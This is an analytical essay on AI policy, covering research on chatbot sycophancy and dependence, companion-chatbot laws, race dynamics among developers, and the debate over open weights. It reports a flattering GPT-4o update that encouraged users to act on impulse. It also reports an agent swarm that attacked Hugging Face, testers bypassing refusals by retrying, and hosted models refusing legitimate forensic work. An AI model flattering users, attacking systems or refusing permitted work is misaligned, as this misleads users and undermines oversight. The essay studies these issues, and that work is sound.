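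Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, and those with access to an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions. At the end, people with the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference was small, and the flattered group spent no less time with others.

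In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers concluded that offering a choice of styles would probably not be enough to prevent harm.

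But wanting comfort is not in itself a mistake. Someone who has just lost her job may prefer sympathy to a critique of her career, and she may know exactly what she is getting. She makes a mistake if she takes the sympathy for impartial advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often made this kind of mistake, describing flattering models as objective, fair or honest.

Accuracy can even make a model less popular. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was right 81.9% of the time when they told it to put accuracy first, and 59.6% with no special instructions. Yet users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of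 the emails they wrote, but with only about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The best evidence against this worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But it still moved people away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made their answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. A more flattering version moved people away from their leanings less, but didn't leave them closer to those leanings than if they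 had decided alone. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, which bears on how developers should design chatbots. To study whether people should have a chatbot at all, the relevant comparison is the one Conlon and Schwardmann made, between a chatbot and no chatbot. They found that a somewhat flattering chatbot was better than none for the decisions they studied. That may not hold for a quarrel with a brother, where the chatbot is given only one side.

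### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether users' approval was a good enough reason to release a more flattering version of GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had changed how it trained the model, partly by rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and completed the release on 25 April.

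The new version of OpenAI's model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and admitted that launching it had been a mistake. Users could not have known to watch for this behaviour, because OpenAI had not announced the update.

The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was therefore better prepared to protect outsiders from its users than to protect the users themselves. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when user trials looked good. This is soft paternalism by a developer. Users lost very little, because OpenAI replaced the version it withdrew with the previous one.

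### Loneliness and dependence

Flattery can mislead someone in a single conversation, but dependence takes longer to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

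People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

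*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also met more people in person and did not work noticeably less. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being.

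Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, not for company. Some said that when they went without it, they asked friends or colleagues for help. A user would hardly notice this harm, because each question to ChatGPT saves time and nothing draws attention to the conversation with a colleague that it replaced. The effect did not depend on daily time spent with AI, which is a reason to be careful about blaming heavy use for the results of the MIT and OpenAI trial.

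Users may also misjudge what they will want later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were designed to be warm and build a relationship with the user, and others to be cold and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Over the same period, they grew sadder about ending conversations with the warm versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health, so someone deciding whether to keep using the chatbot after a pleasant first week would have expected too much of it.

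However, attachment does not have to mean addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion, yet hardly anyone would ban word games.

### Where existing rules draw the line

OpenAI's policy for adults is close to Mill's view. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company talked internally about treating adult users like adults, which meant extending their freedom as far as possible without causing harm. For example, ChatGPT could help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should refuse a teenager. OpenAI would estimate each user's age and apply the rules for teenagers when in doubt. To protect children this way, it would require some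 adults to show identification before the adult rules applied to them.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. It does not require anyone's permission to release a chatbot, but it sets terms for operating one. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is an AI. The operator also needs a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. Judging by Cheng and colleagues' results, telling users that the chatbot is an AI will correct a false belief about who is talking but will not make flattery less persuasive.

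China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft also barred providers from offering elderly users an imitation of a relative. This ban was hard paternalism, because it would have stopped even a clear-headed widow of 75 from hearing an imitation of her late husband when she knew exactly what it was. She could still carry on after reading the reminder to pause, which made it soft paternalism.

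### Regulators are ignorant too

Users' ignorance of the risks is an argument for regulation only if the regulator understands the risks better than they do. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning, but it did the opposite. Senior and junior researchers were wrong about equally often, as were computer scientists and economists. A regulator who relied on expert opinion instead of a trial might have restricted a tool that was improving people's decisions.

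Users also differ, so a rule that is right on average will be wrong for many of them. When Zhao and colleagues asked people who had given up AI for two weeks about their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results. The trial included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who value it most. A single default personality has the same problem. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that none could suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

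Withholding a chatbot can also do harm. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and others that link companion chatbots with greater loneliness. For someone with nobody to call at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all, so a regulator who compares the chatbot with a good friend is using the wrong baseline.

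Regulators' one real advantage is that they can pay for large trials. A user could not have learned from his own experience that two weeks without AI reduces loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, because ordinary changes in how lonely he feels would hide the effect. But he cannot learn from the trial whether he is one of the people whom AI makes lonelier. It therefore makes sense for regulators to measure and publish the average effects, and for each adult to decide what they mean for him.

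### When ignorance would justify a ban

Suppose a companion chatbot is worth $100 a year to each of 1,000 adults, but 50 of them will each suffer $3,000 of harm that they do not foresee. The total harm of $150,000 exceeds the benefit of $100,000, so a ban is better than release without conditions. Now suppose that a warning persuades 30 of the 50 to stay away. The other 970 people gain a total of $97,000, and the 20 who are still harmed lose a total of $60,000, which leaves a net gain of $37,000. In this example, a warning is better than a ban if it persuades at least 18 of the 50.

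The evidence on flattery suggests a warning might persuade fewer people than that. But a design rule that halved the harm to each of the 50 would also make the release worthwhile, with $100,000 of benefit against $75,000 of harm. A regulator should therefore compare a ban with release on the best available terms, not with unconditional release. However, if some of the harm consists of suicides, weighing it against the small pleasures of other users seems wrong, and a regulator could reasonably demand much more evidence of safety.

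If adults don't understand the risks to themselves, that usually justifies setting conditions on a release, but seldom blocking it. None of the trials comes close to showing a harm that would justify keeping general chatbots from adults. The effects are mostly small, and some disappear or reverse when the comparison is with no chatbot at all. A temporary block is easier to defend. If a developer refuses to disclose a known danger or run an obvious test, an authority can delay the release until it does, and users can then choose with better information. Mill did not mean his principle to cover children, so a regulator may keep a companion chatbot from them while leaving it available to their parents.

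Terms work only while somebody can enforce them. A person who downloads a model's weights can remove the warnings and design limits. An adult who does so knowingly has made the kind of choice Mill would protect, but he can also pass the altered copy to a 13-year-old, who will see no warning and face no age check.

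## What happens when any one developer can release?

Several companies usually reach a similar level of capability within months of each other. Suppose that five of them can build a model that writes attack code. If four decide it is too dangerous to release and the fifth releases it, criminals can get it. The fifth company may simply have judged the risk to be lower than the others did, without being greedy or careless.

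Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when each member of a group judges separately whether an action would be good for everyone and any one of them can take it, so the most optimistic member decides for all. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but only one had to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm, and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

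### How the risk grows with the number of developers

Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, the chance of a release is 10% with one developer, 41% with five (1 − 0.9^5) and 65% with ten, even though each developer is equally careful in all three cases.

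If the five developers decided by majority vote, a harmful release would require at least three of them to be wrong at once, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Giving each developer a veto would make a harmful release almost impossible, but if each is 10% likely to mistake a good release for a bad one, at least one of them would wrongly block it 41% of the time.

| Rule for five developers | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release is blocked |
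|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Deciding by majority vote leads to the fewest mistakes overall, but if harmful and good releases are equally common, a veto is better when the harm from a harmful release is at least 47 times the benefit of a good one. That could be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is hardly true of a chatbot that gives poor tax advice.

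A fixed 10% is a simplification, because developers are less likely to misjudge a release that is obviously terrible. Bostrom and colleagues therefore model each party's estimate as the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With five parties, the chance that at least one acts is 58% if the true value is −1, but below 1% if it is −3. The curse is strongest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it, and developers are likely to release a catastrophic model by mistake only if the evidence about the harm is very poor.

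### Three remedies

If developers share their evidence, one whose tests missed a danger can learn about it from the others. This remedy may not be enough, because a developer may not know who else has the capability, a detailed account of the danger may help attackers, and people can still disagree after seeing the same facts.

A developer can also correct its own judgment without talking to anyone. If it is about to release something that others could have released and did not, it should suspect that its estimate of the benefits is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before a party acts on it, assuming that the true values of actions average zero and that both true values and errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is zero for someone deciding alone, 0.54 with two parties, and 1 with four. An AI developer would find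 this hard to apply, because a rival that hasn't released a model may just not have finished it.

The last remedy is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, but a vote is safer because it doesn't leave everyone exposed to one person's mistakes. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the experiments.

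A vote among developers requires deciding who counts as a developer. If only companies able to release a capability could vote, the vote would exclude the most worried company, one that had abandoned the capability because it seemed too dangerous. It would also exclude the millions of people the release would affect.

### Shared mistakes and useful dissent

Developers' mistakes are not fully independent, since they hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests. Suppose that half of each developer's 10% chance of error comes from a flawed test that misleads all five at once. The chance that someone makes the harmful release falls from 41% to 28%, because the mistakes now overlap, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Shared mistakes therefore reduce the curse but also make voting less protective, so a group that votes on releases should seek members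 who test in different ways.

The more serious objection is that a norm of conformity can silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies were often so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good.

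That second excuse does not fit AI companies very well. They earn money by releasing models, so commercial pressure adds to the curse instead of offsetting it. A norm about releases also need not cover speech. A developer could accept the group's decision on a model and still let its employees publish why they disagree.

### A race needs no disagreement

Developers may release too early even when they fully agree about the danger. Suppose companies A and B each have a model ready, and each believes three more months of testing would make its model much safer. The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, after subtracting its own share of the cost of any accidents.

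| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B 80 |
| **A releases early** | A 80, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B waits, A earns 80 by releasing early and 60 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 30 by doing the same and 10 by waiting. So A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release early and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 60 if both had waited. Even if they promised each other to wait, each would gain 20 by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Sharing evidence does not help, because they already agree on it.

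A penalty of more than 20 for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both. It could come from a law, or from customers and employees who avoid reckless companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies partly on the second kind of pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and claims those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also concedes that Anthropic can influence others more when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

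Repetition can help too. If A breaks its promise and B never waits again, A gains 20 once and then earns 30 a round instead of 60. A does better by keeping the promise as long as the chance of another round after each one is at least 40%. But a company might expect its early lead to become permanent, because a better model would help it build the next one faster. The threat of losing B's cooperation later would then do little to deter it. The threat also fails if B cannot see that A has broken the promise.

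### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Amodei called for coordination on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees. He made the call then because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. He defined pacing as giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training.

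His plan had three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists what companies might limit: the computing power used in training, how they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

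*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Such endorsements are weak evidence that a company will wait, because in the payoff table both companies would sincerely prefer that everyone waited and would still release early.

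A legal penalty would have changed that, but President Trump held that no regulation was needed. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) called him a fool for this. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

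On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Anthropic had already started its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

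Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, but no rival had agreed to match them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had also disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The disclosure is some evidence that one company showed restraint, but it would be a poor basis for a pact, because a rival deciding whether to keep waiting would need such evidence much sooner.

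Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Such a promise protects a company from being the only one to wait, but it no longer binds the company if even one rival refuses.

### Why a pact may be illegal

American antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement between developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow development as a limit on output. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much less likely to be seen that way.

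The agreement may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

Companies can still delay their own models, and they can probably exchange information about attacks and vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such exchanges to the sharing of cyber threats, which the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. It considers joint decisions on release timing much riskier. The law therefore leaves room for sharing evidence, which is the best remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but obstructs binding promises to wait, which are the remedy for a race.

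Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow.

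The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to jointly delay dangerous models could also delay harmless ones to keep prices up. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but makers of small custom models cannot. His objection is a good argument for exempting small models, but it does not show that frontier models need no rules.

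Official guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits either. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users filed a proposed class action on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

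Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A law that required every frontier developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other. It could also penalize developers who don't wait, which a promise does not. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei giving a similar reason for preferring regulation, that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

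### Developers in other countries

An American law would not bind a Chinese company that releases a model in China. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this problem. If everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries instead of developers, and the country most optimistic about a release decides whether it happens.

A pact can reduce the unilateralist's curse even if some developers don't join. If six developers decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful model for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is 47%. If five of them follow a majority vote and the sixth stays out, the chance falls to 11%, nearly all of it from the outsider. A partial pact is harder to sustain in a race, because an outsider that keeps going takes customers and eventually the lead from the companies that wait, which gives members a growing reason to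 leave.

How long American companies could wait depends on their lead over Chinese developers. Amodei says that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each wait shortened the lead by its full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, two to six waits would use it up. The lead would actually shrink by less, since other work could continue during each wait. But Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the lead is too short to provide that much time.

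He would protect it by keeping export controls on China while pursuing cooperation on safety. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, but on either estimate a slowdown by American companies alone would probably be too short.

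## Does keeping model weights closed reduce harm?

A lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers lasts only while the leading companies keep their models' weights closed. Once a company publishes the weights, its rivals, criminals and hospitals can all run the model. Keeping weights closed reduces harm if it prevents damage that people could not do with other tools, and if it hinders attackers more than defenders.

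### Why people want open weights

Open weights let a hospital adapt a model to its patients' records without sending the records to anyone. They also let a company avoid depending on one supplier, which was a large part of Meta's case for publishing its Llama models. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Meta also reported that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes open models as "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate".

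Scientists have further reasons to want open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as a study that simulates how people insult each other online. Outsiders who have the weights can look for faults that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in openness, but the paper also lists the limits of open weights. For example, checking where a model's biases come from requires the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release.

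In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. Its staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the leading commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Commey cautions that this is one incident, and that nobody measured how often such refusals happen or how long an exemption would have taken. Hugging Face recommended having a vetted model on one's own machines as a fallback, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. A provider could supply such a fallback model privately, without publishing the weights.

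### The power to cut people off

The political argument for open weights is that a company hosting a model has power over everyone who depends on it, because the company can change or end their access. It could refuse to serve a whole profession or country. It also decides what the model may talk about, and Kapoor and colleagues object that closed models impose one company's view of acceptable behaviour on everybody. With open weights, a university in Jakarta can set different rules from a company in San Francisco.

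According to Commey, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires US agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing the agencies' national-security systems. Foreign governments have the same reason to worry about American vendors, and they also have reason to worry about the US government, which chose the first customers of GPT-5.6 Sol that same month.

A company that cites safety as its reason for keeping weights closed may also have unstated commercial reasons. Closed weights protect subscription revenue and keep users dependent on the company whether or not they make anyone safer, so the company may restrict its model more than society would want. Open developers have their own interests, such as undercutting a rival's product, and most of the harm from misuse of their models also falls on others.

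The cost of hardware limits how far open weights spread this power. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla described the model as open but not something most people who have it can run. A small hospital that rents access from a hosting company can at least move to another host if the first treats it badly. Open weights also don't reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips. And the developer can stop publishing new weights, in which case users would keep a working copy that fell further behind newer models every month.

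### Models that may be too dangerous to publish

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the best-known case for keeping some weights closed. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm, and doubted that the models of 2023 were capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected later models to help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not publish the weights of such models, at least initially.

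One argument for keeping model weights closed relies on a difference between AI models and ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, volunteers can usually fix it, and users want the fix. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to remove, and people who want to exploit it have reason to keep the old version. They can also train the model further to disable its safeguards or strengthen the dangerous ability. Tests of the original model therefore do not show how dangerous the altered copies will be.

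Later tests support the point about safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing in a joint British and American evaluation. These safeguards were weak to begin with, so the results do not show how long a well-made one would last. But according to AISI, anyone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

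Seger and colleagues also thought that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as by giving researchers and auditors special access. Such access would meet many scientific needs, but it would not satisfy people who want open weights because they distrust the developer, since the developer could withdraw it.

### What does publishing a model add?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test of an open model's marginal risk with six steps:

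1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) set out steps for assessing how much risk open models add, and found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed them. It also found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the risk from forged sexual images, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person. Many such generators ran on an ordinary laptop.

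Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw, and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) that works against anyone still waiting for the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 wrote exploits this way for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Each exploit needed a single click from the victim.

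Attackers could build exploits from patches before open models existed, but it took expertise in reverse engineering that few people have. Closed models can do it too. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and that its public models could build some after the company switched off their safeguards. How much GLM-5.3 helps therefore depends on the attacker. A state agency with its own experts saves some money. Criminals without such experts gain an ability that the provider of a closed model would try to deny them, and no provider can cut off their access.

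Mozilla could reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. That is much harder for the maker of a hospital scanner whose customers install updates once a year. The test shows that the exploits work but not how many criminals will build them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to misuse, which is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks. Even so, the marginal risk is clearly larger than the one Kapoor and colleagues found for a related threat in 2024, when they knew of no case of criminals using an open model to find flaws automatically.

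Suppose a small group with some training in biology wants to make a known pathogen. Open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information they would need, compared with the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, because the group would also need materials and laboratory skill.

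These studies are too old to settle the question for the models of 2026. A newer model might help by working out why an experiment had failed, which a search engine cannot do. The cyber results do not settle the question either, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. Anthropic considers the danger serious enough to block most biology research requests in Fable, and anyone who had Fable's weights could remove that block.

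The evidence is therefore weak both for and against the claim that an open model would add biological risk. Mistakes would also be harder to repair than in the Firefox case, because a software update cannot protect people against a new epidemic. Before publishing a very capable model, a developer could remove the safeguards itself and compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet and existing open models. Without this test, two studies from 2024 are a poor reason to publish.

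The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will do after people have trained it further. It would reserve the strictest testing for open models more capable than any closed one. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their test is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it covers only the risks people have thought of and does not weigh them against the benefits.

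### How much time does withholding buy?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights falls once somebody else publishes a comparable model, so the value of keeping weights closed depends on how soon that happens. Researchers estimate the delay by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases.

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, lists several of its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated a lag of about three months. By May 2026 it put the average since January at four months on its index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is similar at 4.4 months, though Mozilla campaigns for open models.

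AISI studied hacking in July 2026 and found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. It did less well on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure for GLM-5.3, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days for two later models.

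| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The estimates use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap in hacking ability had widened since July. Together they suggest that withholding a model's weights delays the public from downloading a similar model by roughly three to seven months.

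The wait may be longer after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its July result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). People with modest equipment also wait longer. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of a widely used index, a much larger gap than for hosted models.

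On the other hand, the lag exists only because the leading companies withhold their weights, and it would disappear if one of them published its newest model. A law could prevent that in one country. However, the US government's review of new models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Who has to wait?

Three to seven months is the public's wait. A spy agency may steal the weights sooner, while a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software may take much longer to get a usable model. Commey built a mathematical model around this difference. It is a preprint by a single author, and its inputs are illustrations, not measurements. A laboratory in the model has a finished AI system that helps with both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

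- Controlled access: the weights stay closed, and people use hosted or otherwise restricted access.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the system early, and the laboratory publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes immediately with hardly any safeguards.

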